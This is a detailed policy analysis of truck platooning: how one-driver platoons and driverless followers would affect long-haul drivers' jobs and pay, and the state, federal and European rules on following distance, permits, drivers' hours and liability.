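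Viscelli thinks the new jobs at hubs will resemble driving containers to and from seaports. Port drivers earned about $29,000 as contractors and $35,000 as employees. A long-haul driver with an average income would lose between a third and nearly half of it by moving to such a job.

Annual pay doesn't account for differences in hours, however. Viscelli says many long-haul drivers work 80 hours a week or more. At 80 hours a week for 50 weeks, a salary of $46,641 comes to less than $12 an hour. Port drivers averaged 59 hours a week, so the contractors among them earned just under $10 an hour. Local delivery van drivers earned about $36,000, or $18 an hour if they worked 40 hours a week. Most long-haul drivers would earn less per year in local work, but some might earn more per hour and sleep at home.

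Whether hub work turns out like port work depends largely on who pays for drivers' waiting time. More than 80% of the port drivers in the surveys Viscelli cites were contractors, and trucking companies had little reason to shorten queues when the driver bore the cost. Short trips also let people enter the business with an old, cheap truck, which pushes pay down. One developer told GAO that local wages might rise instead, because cheaper long-distance transport would increase demand for freight. Hubs may also differ from ports, and one that schedules its trailers well might have much shorter queues. But two of the studies GAO reviewed predicted that displaced long-haul drivers would compete for the local jobs, which would hold wages down even at an efficient hub.

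Location is another obstacle. Viscelli notes that many experienced long-haul drivers live in rural areas, far from other well-paid work, while the hubs would be beside motorways on the edges of cities. Drivers who make several short trips a day have to live near the hub, whereas long-haul drivers can live almost anywhere because they sleep in the truck.

### Lead drivers and remote drivers

Viscelli considers the one-driver platoon the only form of automation that would almost certainly make driving a more skilled job. The lead driver would be responsible for more freight and equipment, as drivers who pull several trailers are today. With regular runs between hubs, that driver could also get home more often. Viscelli therefore recommends that governments favour these platoons over single driverless trucks.

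His argument is stronger on skill than on pay. A carrier can afford to pay the lead driver more because it saves the wages of several other drivers, but it may not have to if several displaced drivers compete for each lead job. Either way, drivers as a group would earn less. If the leader of a five-truck platoon earned twice the old wage, total wages on that stretch would still fall by 60%.

Platoons need experienced lead drivers but would remove many of the jobs in which drivers gain experience. Carriers that haul full trailers train most of America's new long-haul drivers, and the jobs at these carriers are the most exposed to automation. Carriers could train lead drivers in simulators or on local routes, though neither would give a new driver much practice at driving long nights on a motorway.

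Remote driving could employ some former drivers, but it would need fewer people. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated trucks in the Netherlands driven entirely from a control centre. When a truck stopped to load or unload, its remote driver could take over another. The simulated company never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per truck to avoid delays, and 0.4 were enough if it accepted a small delay.

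The simulation covered only driving, and a real company would also need people to load trucks, check cargo and deal with customers. The simulation's result still weakens the prediction that local driving will absorb displaced long-haul drivers. If remote drivers took over the trips between hubs and customers, 100 local jobs might become 40 to 60 jobs in a control room, plus some work at the loading docks. Viscelli considered remote driving on city streets the least likely of his six scenarios, because it requires costly equipment and a radio connection that does not fail.

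### Would a driver shortage absorb the loss?

Axios puts the American driver shortage in 2021 at a record 80,000, about as many as the 82,000 jobs that platoons would remove in the starting case. If the shortage were real and lasting, the jobs removed could mostly be ones that carriers can't fill.

Viscelli doubts that the driver shortage is real. The American Trucking Associations have reported a shortage of tens of thousands of drivers almost continually since at least 2005, based on employers' estimates of how many they would hire. Annual turnover was 95% at large carriers of full trailers but only 7% at carriers that combine shipments, which pay much better. If people able to drive trucks were scarce, every kind of carrier should struggle to keep them. More than 10 million Americans hold a commercial driving licence, but only about 3 million trucks require one. Some holders do other work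 that needs the licence, but Viscelli thinks several million have tried long-haul driving and left.

He also cites research by Stephen Burks and colleagues on more than 5,000 people hired by one large carrier. About 90% were new to the work, and half of all the hires left within 28 weeks. Many of the rest left after a year, when the company forgave their training debt. The carrier could evidently hire people but not keep them under the conditions it offered.

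Pay rose too slowly to suggest a severe shortage of drivers. According to GAO, the average wage of heavy-truck drivers, adjusted for inflation, grew 3.3% in five years, from $43,094 in 2012 to $44,500 in 2017. The average includes local drivers, so long-haul pay may have risen faster, but employers severely short of workers would usually have to offer more.

Carriers can reasonably reply that many firms compete to haul full trailers, so one that raised wages and prices on its own would soon lose customers. It may therefore be unable to hire enough drivers at any wage it can afford, even though the country has enough potential drivers, and a driverless follower would solve that problem.

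The vacancies would still be of little help to displaced drivers, because most are for the same long-distance jobs that platoons would take over. A driver who lost a $69,000 job driving between terminals could fill one of these vacancies, earn $15,000 to $23,000 less a year, and then lose that job too when the new employer bought driverless trucks.

Torc claims more broadly that over 240,000 truck-driving jobs will become available each year through 2033. Most such openings arise when drivers leave. In the official projection for 2016 to 2026 that GAO reports, only 10,000 of over 200,000 annual openings were new jobs. A carrier that adopts platoons can leave the vacancies of departing drivers unfilled, which would eliminate both the openings and the jobs.

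### Leaving by the ordinary door

Carriers can shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing drivers who quit or retire. GAO reports that more than 6% of heavy-truck drivers were expected to leave for another occupation each year, and another 4% to stop working. Turnover at large carriers is much higher, mostly because drivers move from one company to another.

If 10% of Viscelli's 294,000 drivers leave each year, about 29,000 jobs fall vacant in the first year. Platoons could then remove 82,000 jobs over ten years, an average of 8,200 a year, without forcing anyone out. If they removed the same number in two years, 41,000 jobs would go each year, and carriers would have to dismiss about 12,000 drivers in the first year. Departures would match the job losses if the losses were spread over about three years.

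PAVE's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, a coalition's summary of the Department of Transportation study, likewise assumes that drivers keep changing occupation at the usual rate. That assumption could fail if other jobs become scarce, because drivers will then stay longer. Departures are also uneven across carriers. A carrier with loyal drivers on busy routes has the best conditions for platoons but the fewest people leaving. Even a gradual decline without dismissals removes jobs that younger people would have taken.

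Growth in freight could replace some of the lost work. Torc expects American trucks to carry 24% more tonnage in 2035 than in 2024. If driver-hours rose in proportion, the growth would offset a 19% cut in hours per tonne. Two-truck platoons in the starting case would then leave slightly more driving work than in 2024, and five-truck platoons would leave 11% less.

Freight growth would offset far less of the job loss from single driverless trucks than from one-driver platoons. Every additional platoon would need another driver, while driverless trucks would need human drivers only at the two ends of each trip. The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers calculated that 50% more freight would offset only about 5 percentage points of the 94% of hours at risk from driverless trucks.

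### Records that could settle the dispute

Carriers that already run one-driver platoons could provide the most useful evidence by publishing the paid hours needed to move each tonne before and after the change, including the work of lead drivers, hub staff, local drivers, remote operators and repair crews. Counting only the drivers removed from following trucks exaggerates the loss, while new vacancies alone don't show how many jobs have gone. KargoBot could provide such figures now for a route that previously used ordinary trucks.

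Researchers would need wage and vacancy data for long-haul drivers alone to test the shortage claim, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics told GAO that it did not plan to separate these drivers from other heavy-truck drivers. The industry would have a strong case if carriers raised pay substantially and still could not find enough drivers. If turnover at carriers of full trailers fell towards the 7% seen elsewhere once they paid more and sent drivers home regularly, Viscelli's explanation would be right.

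Even if the total number of trucking jobs stayed the same, displaced drivers might not have recovered, because other people might have taken the new local jobs. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual drivers for several years and compare their hourly pay, annual income, working hours and time at home with those of similar drivers on routes without platoons. Tax and payroll records could supply most of the income data, but many contractors pay for their own trucks, so researchers would have to subtract fuel, repair and loan costs before comparing incomes.

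## Legal obstacles in the United States

How soon platoons could remove American driving jobs depends partly on the law. A carrier's first obstacle is state traffic law, because each state decides how closely one truck may follow another. If the following trucks have nobody on board, the carrier also needs permission to run driverless trucks and must comply with federal safety rules written on the assumption that every cab has a person in it.

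### How close a truck may follow

Many states require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which depends on speed, traffic and the condition of the road. A carrier can argue that 20 metres is prudent for a truck that starts braking a tenth of a second after the one ahead. But a police officer may disagree, as may a jury after a crash, so the carrier can't be sure beforehand that its gap is legal.

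Other states set a minimum distance in feet for trucks outside towns. Gaweesh, Eghan and colleagues (2025) reviewed state laws for Montana's transportation department in *Assessing The Impacts and Challenges of Truck Platooning on Highway Infrastructure*. The table converts some of the distances they list.

| Minimum distance | In metres | Time at 80 km/h | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 30 m | 1.4 s | California (vehicles in a caravan) |
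| 200 feet | 61 m | 2.7 s | Arkansas |
| 300 feet | 91 m | 4.1 s | Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, New Mexico |
| 400 feet | 122 m | 5.5 s | Louisiana |
| 500 feet | 152 m | 6.9 s | Michigan, Nevada, Wisconsin |

ENSEMBLE's final gap of 33 metres would satisfy only California's rule, and KargoBot's gap of 20 metres would satisfy none of the state rules. Kramer (2019) reports that the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considered fixed-distance laws the biggest obstacle to platoons. The institute counted 11 states whose fixed distances would probably prevent proper tests.

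Supporters of platoons object that the required following distances allow for human reaction time, an allowance that linked trucks don't need. But the distances also leave room for an overtaking car to pull in between two trucks, which a radio link doesn't provide.

Most states that have changed their laws exempt the trucks behind the leader from the rule against following too closely. Georgia's 2017 law, for example, exempts every vehicle in a coordinated platoon except the first, which must still keep an ordinary distance from the traffic ahead. The vehicles must use a vehicle-to-vehicle link that coordinates their movement automatically.

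In April 2019, Kramer counted 19 states that had exempted platoons or set up a testing programme. Gaweesh and colleagues listed 23 states with platooning laws as of February 2025. Two of these, Florida and North Dakota, have no explicit exemption, and California's exemption covered only tests and was due to lapse in January 2024. That leaves about 20 states with a lasting exemption. Their list omits Texas, where a 2017 law lets drivers use linked braking systems to help them keep a safe distance.

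The number probably changed little in 2026. *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reported around June that most state legislatures had finished for the year without passing any bill on automated vehicles. The two new laws it names, in Tennessee and Utah, deal with traffic fines and liability.

### Conditions for using the exemption

An exemption often comes with limits on the platoon and a plan that the carrier must file. Gaweesh and colleagues describe the following conditions.

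| State | Most trucks allowed | Driver in each follower? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | No limit given | No, since 2023 | Automatic if the state doesn't reject the plan within 45 days |
| Kentucky | 2 | Yes | State decides within 30 days |
| Michigan | No limit given | Yes, except on roads for automated vehicles | Automatic if the state doesn't reject the plan within 30 days |
| Minnesota | 3 | Yes | Plan valid for up to a year |
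| Pennsylvania | 3 | Yes | State must approve the plan |
| Tennessee | No limit given | Yes | 30-day review of the plan |
| West Virginia | 3 | No, the automated system counts as the driver | State sets the rules |

A platoon with a driver in every truck can meet all of these conditions, although its carrier has more paperwork than a carrier running ordinary trucks. For a platoon with only one driver, the limits on length matter as much as the rules on drivers. By Wei's figures, a limit of three trucks would cap the carrier's saving at 13.3% of freight cost.

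States have good reason to limit the length of platoons, since shorter ones are easier to overtake or merge around. Louisiana bans platoons from two-lane highways. Minnesota requires platoons to leave safe gaps for merging vehicles, which would probably reduce fuel savings near junctions, as it did in Britain.

South Dakota's permit costs $60 a year and has unusually specific conditions. Platoons must stay on interstate highways, and they can't use Interstate 90 during the Sturgis Motorcycle Rally. The permit doesn't apply when visibility is below half a mile or when snow or ice makes the road slippery. This rules out the winter driving for which Lu and colleagues most want a human driver in the lead truck, although a skilled driver there can't give the trucks behind more grip.

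Arkansas originally required an attentive driver in every truck in a platoon, but in 2023 it dropped this requirement for all but the lead truck. Kentucky's legislature passed a similar bill the same year that required a licensed driver only in the lead truck, but the governor vetoed it.

Some laws also specify how a platoon is classified. Under Michigan law, the lead truck is not considered to be towing the others, and the platoon is not a "combination of vehicles". Without such a clause, an inspector could treat three linked trucks as one vehicle, and the carrier could face the length limits and licence requirements for trucks pulling several trailers.

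### An empty follower in Texas and California

A law that exempts a following truck from the minimum-distance rule doesn't necessarily allow it to drive without anyone aboard. For several years Texas required no advance permission for driverless vehicles. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can run commercial vehicles without a human driver. It must declare, among other things, that each vehicle can obey traffic law, is insured and can stop safely if its automated system can't continue. The department can suspend a company that endangers the public.

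Texas sets no minimum test distance, so a developer could apply as soon as it is ready to make these declarations. KargoBot's type of follower, which steers itself and handles junctions, might qualify as an automated vehicle in its own right. It is less clear whether a truck designed only to follow would qualify. If it loses its leader and can only stop in a traffic lane, Texas officials would have to decide whether that is a safe stop.

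California's rules are much more demanding. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company first tests its trucks with a safety driver aboard, then tests them with nobody driving, and finally applies to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles in each of the two testing stages.

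Companies can do much of this testing outside California. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says that up to 400,000 miles can be driven elsewhere. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California. The two figures agree if the 400,000-mile limit applies separately to the stages with and without a safety driver, leaving 100,000 miles to be driven in California in each.

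A following truck with no driver would need a permit like any other driverless truck. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the testing rules, bans driving in autonomous mode on public roads except as the regulations permit. The developer would have to put a safety driver in the following truck for the first 500,000 miles, even though the lead truck also has a driver. If each following truck covers 100,000 miles a year, ten of them would need a year to complete both stages of testing, with and then without a safety driver, not counting the time the DMV takes to review the applications.

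The million miles alone would provide little evidence about whether platoons are safer than ordinary trucks. By the formula used earlier for crash records, driving that far (about 1.6 million kilometres) without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that platoons crash less than once every 540,000 kilometres or so. If ordinary trucks crash once per million kilometres, platoons could still crash nearly twice as often.

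The DMV therefore also requires a safety case with evidence on at least 14 topics, and can ask outside experts to examine it. According to Covington, companies objected that the requirement goes further than the industry's definition of a safety case, and worried that outside experts would see confidential material. The DMV rejected the first objection and said contracts would protect confidential material. Requiring a safety case makes sense for platoons, because a developer could cover most of its test miles on easy roads and never lose the radio link in a dangerous place.

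Developers have a stronger complaint about changes to an approved system. Seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation, require a modified permit, which can require more mileage and paperwork. A developer that wanted to let its following trucks start driving alone might have to repeat part of the process. The DMV can also defend this rule, because following another truck does little to test whether a truck can choose its own lane around debris.

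The lead driver's legal role depends on how much control that driver has over the following trucks. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote drivers, who need a special permit, from remote assistants, who need only a driving licence. A lead driver who can steer a following truck from the first cab would probably count as a remote driver. One who only approves a lane change seems closer to a remote assistant, and one who only drives the first truck may be neither.

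California could also fine or restrict the followers separately from their leader. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. At 50 km/h, a line of six trucks, about 200 metres long in total, takes 14 seconds to pass a traffic light, so the leader could cross legally while the last follower runs a red light. The manufacturer would get the notice, even though a human driver had led the truck there.

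Even with a permit, trucks in a platoon of three or more would probably have to stay 100 feet apart if California hasn't renewed its exemption for tests. The Teamsters' lawsuit could still overturn the new rules on heavy trucks.

Colorado's governor vetoed bills in 2025 and 2026 that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving vehicles. The 2026 bill would have applied until 2031. New Jersey, Illinois and Washington DC were considering bills to allow automated vehicles when Venable published its newsletter, so carriers couldn't assume they were allowed to run driverless following trucks there.

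### Does riding in a follower count as driving?

Once the states have agreed, the carrier must also comply with federal limits on drivers' hours. After 10 hours off duty, a driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Driving time means all time at the controls of a truck in operation, so a person at the wheel of a following truck is driving even if the system controls the speed and steering.

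Carriers would like some of those hours not to count, so that a platoon could travel farther in a day. The British and Swedish findings on drivers' workload and sleepiness give regulators little reason to agree.

If the follower drives itself, a person's time in its passenger seat usually counts as on duty but not as driving, so it uses up part of the 14-hour window. Time asleep in a proper sleeper berth counts as rest. Two people could therefore keep six trucks moving for most of the day by taking turns, one leading while the other slept in a follower. This would remove much of the advantage that single driverless trucks have on long routes.

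But the sleeper rules assume that someone else is driving the truck while the person sleeps. A carrier would want a written answer from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, before relying on this. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) includes hours of service among the questions that driverless trucks raise, but doesn't name it in its list of regulations that FMCSA's planned rule could amend.

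### Triangles, inspections and licences

When a truck stops on a highway for anything other than traffic, its driver must put out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes. A driverless truck can't do this, so the self-driving companies Waymo and Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the agency found that the companies hadn't supplied enough data.

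Aurora sued, then dropped the case in October 2025. That month, FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) gave the company a three-month waiver, which the agency later renewed. Aurora also applied for a five-year exemption. CCJ's *Trucking news and briefs for Thursday, April 16, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had 109 heavy trucks at the time and expected thousands to use the exemption within five years. Aurora also suggested letting ordinary trucks use the lights.

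FMCSA granted an exemption that lets certain Level 4 autonomous trucks use amber warning lights instead of triangles from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Cruz (2026) describes the conditions in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The lights must have a backup power supply and come on within five minutes. Trucks that use them can't carry hazardous materials. The operator must report certain crashes to FMCSA within five days. Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the same conditions.

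The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, objected that Aurora had not tested the lights in enough weather, traffic and road conditions. Other groups said that bends, hills or the trailer itself could hide the lights from view. FMCSA concluded that the lights would be at least as safe as warning triangles, partly because nobody has to walk into traffic to place them.

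In a human-led platoon, the driver can put out warning triangles where a truck's lights would be hidden. If six trucks stop together, the lead driver can walk the 200 metres to the last one and place them behind it in less than three minutes of walking. But if only one follower stops and the walk back to it takes eight minutes, only two of the ten minutes allowed would remain. A follower that qualifies as Level 4 could use its lights in the meantime, but one that needs a leader might not qualify, so its carrier would have to rely on the driver reaching it on foot.

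The lead driver could also inspect cargo. Federal rules generally require drivers to check their cargo within the first 50 miles and at intervals after that, unless the load is sealed or can't practically be checked. A driverless truck traveling alone has nobody to do this on the way. In a platoon, the lead driver can stop and check every truck, but each stop delays all of them.

Police inspections are another difficulty, because a driverless truck has no one on board to show an officer its papers. Kodiak is working with PrePass, a company that helps trucks skip roadside checks, on a system that would let officers see a driverless truck's inspection record and decide whether to stop it. In California, heavy driverless trucks must stop at weigh stations, so a platoon's driverless followers would have to pull in even if an officer waved the leader through.

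The lead driver needs a commercial licence, but federal rules set no special qualification for leading driverless trucks. FMCSA's planned rule may change this, since it covers licences and driver qualifications. A separate test would make sense for anyone who has to judge whether a 200-metre line of trucks can change lanes. Carriers would probably object if each state set its own test.

### Washington's plans

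On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a strategy for automated vehicles that runs to 2030. The strategy doesn't change any rules. Its most important item for trucking is a planned FMCSA rule on how safety regulations should apply to self-driving trucks. The agency has been asking for comments on this since 2018. A formal proposal was due in August 2026 but had not appeared by 3 September.

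The department's approach gives platoons little help with state traffic law. According to Lockridge, states will keep their authority over licences, traffic rules and enforcement, and the department will encourage them to be more consistent but won't override them. It also doesn't expect states to build special infrastructure for automated vehicles, so a platoon can't rely on a roadside transmitter to signal when it should spread out before a bridge.

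The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, is working on two other changes that matter to platoons. In October, Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the agency had proposed to allow special lights on self-driving vehicles and to remove unnecessary requirements for manual controls. The lights could show other drivers that no one is aboard a following truck. California already requires a visible signal that the automated system is on, although federal law may not leave that decision to states. The new lights might resolve this possible conflict.

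The change to manual controls would matter most for followers with no cab, like KargoBot's carrier. Until NHTSA changes its standards, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption, but an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two or three years. Conventional trucks with added sensors don't have this problem because they still have a steering wheel and pedals.

Congress could do more than the department. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, would set national safety requirements for automated trucks and let FMCSA override certain state rules. The House transport committee approved it 62 to 2 on 21 May 2026. At that point, it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. According to Covington (2026), the industry largely supports the bill, although it would require a person aboard automated trucks that carry hazardous materials.

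The bill could make it easier to send single driverless trucks across the country without fully removing the legal obstacles to platoons. If FMCSA overrode state rules on who must be aboard but not state traffic laws, a following truck with no one aboard might be legal in every state but still have to stay 500 feet behind the lead truck in some of them. A bill for platoons would have to cover both the rules on who must be aboard and those on following distance.

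A second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require NHTSA to write safety rules for all kinds of automated vehicles. In May, a House committee discussed adding it to another vehicle bill, but members wanted more work on the text.

The Connected Vehicle Security Act could matter more to one-driver platoons than either. It would ban automated-driving software from companies owned or controlled by China, among other countries, in vehicles sold or used in the United States. Members of both parties introduced it in April and May 2026. KargoBot and Pony.ai have far more experience of one-driver platoons than any American company, so American carriers would have to wait for a domestic developer to build such a system. Supporters of the ban see foreign control of trucks as a security risk, and that risk is serious when the software can brake several 40-tonne trucks at once.

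### From Little Rock to Nashville

A three-truck platoon with one driver could legally leave Little Rock, Arkansas, on Interstate 40, provided the state hadn't rejected its plan. It could not legally continue into Tennessee, about 135 miles away, because that state requires a licensed driver in every commercial truck in a platoon. One driver would otherwise have enough hours to reach Nashville, which is about 350 miles from Little Rock, or a little over six hours at 55 mph.

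The platoon would therefore have to stop in West Memphis, on the Arkansas side of the Mississippi River, to pick up two more drivers. The three trucks could then continue as a platoon with a driver in every truck, if Tennessee had accepted a second plan.

The stop removes most of the wage saving. With a driver in each truck, the trip takes 3 × 350 = 1,050 driver-miles. With one driver in Arkansas and three in Tennessee, it takes 135 + (3 × 215) = 780. That cuts driver-miles by 26%, compared with 67% if one driver could lead the platoon the whole way. The carrier also has to pay the two extra drivers to get to West Memphis and wait there.

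The carrier might avoid the stop by breaking up the platoon at the river. Another Tennessee law, from 2017, allows vehicles with advanced automation to drive without a person aboard under certain conditions. Followers able to drive alone could therefore cross the bridge separately, at an ordinary distance, and rejoin the leader in Nashville. Tennessee would then allow the two trucks to travel with no human nearby, but not to follow a human driver in a platoon.

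This odd result probably arose because Tennessee wrote its platoon law in 2017, when American platoons had a driver in every truck. The requirement made sense for followers that couldn't steer themselves. Carriers could reasonably ask the state to apply it only to those followers, as Arkansas has in effect done. In the meantime, a developer can avoid the problem by staying within one large state, as Aurora and Kodiak do between Dallas and Houston.

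### Who pays when a follower hits someone

If a car cut in between the trucks on the Arkansas stretch and braked, and the driverless follower hit it, courts would have to apply the ordinary law on negligence and defective products, because no American carrier runs one-driver platoons as a regular business. The injured person could sue everyone who may have contributed to the crash, and the outcome would depend largely on why the follower failed to stop.

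| Likely cause | Who would probably pay | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The follower had worn brakes or a badly secured load | The carrier that owns or operates it | Repair and loading records |
| The software saw the car but braked too late | The system maker | Sensor and braking data |
| The lead driver took the platoon into a gap that was too short | The lead driver's employer | Video from the lead truck |
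| The radio failed and the follower didn't widen the gap | The system maker, or the carrier if it ignored earlier faults | Radio and maintenance records |
| A partner fleet's truck sent false braking data | The partner fleet or the maker of its system | Messages recorded by both trucks |

The lead driver could be personally liable too, but an employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. An exemption from the following-distance law would stop the injured person from arguing that the short gap was illegal in itself, but a jury could still hold the carrier liable if it found that a 20-metre gap was careless in heavy rain.

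A crash may have several causes. If a jury set damages at $2 million and put 50% of the fault on the system maker, 30% on the follower's carrier and 20% on the leader's employer, they would owe $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000. In some states each pays only its own share, so the injured person could lose half the money if the system maker had gone out of business, as Peloton and Locomation did. In other states the injured person could collect the full $2 million from a carrier, which would then have to seek the other shares from the other two.

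States have begun to deal with parts of this problem. West Virginia treats the automated system as the vehicle's driver and requires the vehicle to be insured. Minnesota requires liability insurance for each truck in a platoon, and California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages. Treating software as the driver settles who was driving, but software can't pay damages, so the law or a contract still has to name a person or company that will.

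Platoons that mix fleets most need a contract that divides the cost of a crash between the companies. The leader's company could agree to pay for mistakes by its driver, each carrier for the condition of its own trucks, and the system maker for software and radio faults. All of them would have to keep their data and share it after a crash, or they could spend years arguing about which truck braked first. The contract would bind only the companies and couldn't take away an injured person's right to sue them.

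If every truck in a platoon has a driver, a rise in insurance premiums could easily exceed the savings from platooning. For a carrier that pays $10,000 a year to insure a truck, an 8.4% increase would cancel the $840 that the truck might save on fuel. A carrier whose following truck has no driver could absorb a much larger increase, because it might save about $60,000 a year in wages.

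## Legal obstacles in Europe, Britain, Japan and China

A truck platoon can become illegal when it crosses a state line in the United States, a national border in Europe, or a provincial or even city boundary in China. In Europe and China, as in the United States, different authorities often set the rules on who must be aboard, how closely a truck may follow and whether the truck is approved.

### A driver for every vehicle

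Most European countries belong to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles to have a driver who can control it at all times. A platoon with a driver in every truck meets this requirement, but a following truck with an empty cab didn't meet it until countries amended the treaty.

A 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic allowed systems that influence how a vehicle is driven, provided they meet UN vehicle regulations or the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment helped systems that steer or hold a gap, but it still required a driver in the cab. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, the driver requirement is met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation.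 The article applies only within the country that made those rules, so if Germany allowed a following truck with no driver, France would not have to.

The treaty defines a "combination of vehicles" as coupled vehicles that travel as a unit, which fits a tractor and trailer better than trucks linked by radio. A carrier might still argue that a platoon is a combination, so one driver was enough even before the amendment. But the platoon's length would then be a problem, because EU law normally limits an articulated lorry to 16.5 metres, and two of them with a 20-metre gap would measure 53 metres.

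The treaty is more flexible about the gap between vehicles. Article 13 requires drivers to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly stops. Outside towns, heavy vehicles must normally also leave room for an overtaking vehicle to move in, but countries may exempt convoys or drop the requirement on roads with two lanes in each direction. Many countries have nevertheless set their own minimum distance.

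### Germany's 50 metres

On German motorways, a truck of more than 3.5 tonnes travelling faster than 50 km/h must stay at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead. At 80 km/h, that is a gap of 2.25 seconds. The trucks in EDDI, the German trial, usually drove about 15 metres apart, so MAN and DB Schenker needed an exemption, and its conditions reduced their fuel savings.

The rule also affects more cautious designs. ENSEMBLE's final version, with a driver in every truck and a 33-metre gap, needs no change to EU vehicle law, but the gap is 17 metres shorter than the rule requires on German motorways.

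German authorities can exempt a particular applicant, which suits a trial with two trucks on one route. A matching service would pair trucks from different carriers on many routes, so those carriers would need a general rule that lets any truck with an approved link drive closer to the one ahead.

A German law on Level 4 vehicles, in force since July 2021, allows a truck to drive with nobody aboard. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible for the roads approves the area where it will operate. The vehicle must be able to do all the driving in that area by itself. A human "technical supervisor" must be available to switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

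A following truck might qualify if it steers itself and can operate without the lead truck, but probably not if it works only behind another truck. The lead driver would also make a poor technical supervisor, because they can't safely study a proposed manoeuvre on a screen while driving a 40-tonne truck.

A following truck that qualified would still have to obey traffic law, including the 50-metre rule. Germany could therefore approve a truck to drive with an empty cab but still forbid it to follow its leader closely enough to save much fuel. A carrier that mainly wants to save wages could accept the longer gap. At 50 metres the follower can still receive the leader's braking messages, though more cars would probably cut in.

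### Is a follower's driver resting?

EU law lets a truck driver drive for four and a half hours before a 45-minute break, and normally for nine hours a day. A break must be free of driving and all other work. The following drivers in EDDI had to supervise the system, so they were driving. Someone who only had to be ready to take over would not be on a break either, because the rules count anyone carried in a vehicle to be available for driving as a driver.

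Two drivers who share a truck have more freedom. One may take the 45-minute break in the passenger seat while the other drives, as long as the one resting doesn't help the driver. As with the American sleeper-berth rules, it is unclear whether this rule covers someone resting in a driverless follower. A carrier can avoid the question by seating both drivers in the lead truck.

Those two drivers could keep a platoon moving for 18 hours by taking turns. Both would then need at least nine hours of rest, and EU law, unlike American law, counts daily rest in a truck only if the truck is parked. A European platoon could therefore run for at most 18 hours in every 27, or two-thirds of the time, while a driverless truck that works 20 hours a day runs 83% of the time.

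### What an approval in Brussels covers

Before a manufacturer can sell a truck model across the EU, an authority in one member state must approve its design. The other member states must accept this decision, which is called type approval. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 includes in its requirements for automated vehicles a common data format, "for instance for multi-brand vehicle platooning". This provision would help trucks of different makes exchange data, but it does not authorise them to travel close together or without a driver in the cab.

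The Commission's 2022 rules on automated driving systems are more useful to a one-driver platoon. They set out how authorities approve vehicles that drive without supervision, including goods vehicles on fixed routes between hubs. A follower running between two transfer hubs fits this description if it can do all the driving itself. The Commission at first limited these approvals to small production runs, and member states still decide where and how approved vehicles may operate.

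A new UN regulation could extend the same principle beyond the EU. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled partly with AI, tracks UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party adopted a document explaining how to interpret both. In November the EU, Britain, Japan, China, the United States, Canada and Australia proposed starting work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

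Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it. China and the United States take part only in the system of global technical regulations, which they write into national law without accepting foreign approvals. Europe and China would therefore not accept each other's truck approvals. Neither kind of regulation replaces national traffic law, so a truck approved under Regulation No. 185 would still have to stay 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead in Germany.

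### From Lille to Duisburg

A platoon from Lille to Duisburg by way of Antwerp and Eindhoven would cross three borders in just over 300 kilometres. At 80 km/h, one driver could make the trip without a break. The table shows what each country requires of heavy trucks on the motorways along the route.

| Country | Minimum gap for heavy trucks | Is a 20-metre gap legal? |
|---|---|---|
| France | 50 m between trucks travelling at the same speed | Only with an exemption |
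| Belgium | 50 m | Only with an exemption |
| Netherlands | No fixed distance, but the driver must be able to stop in the clear road ahead | Depends on how police and courts judge it |
| Germany | 50 m above 50 km/h | Only with an exemption |

The carrier would need three exemptions if every truck had a driver. If the following trucks had no drivers, it would also need permission from each of the four countries to run them that way. With type approval, that makes eight decisions. If any one country refused, the platoon might have to stop at the border and take on drivers.

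The June 2026 declaration on cross-border tests may make national authorities more willing to cooperate, but it doesn't exempt anyone from traffic rules. AsiaOne reported in September that only a handful of European countries had rules allowing self-driving tests.

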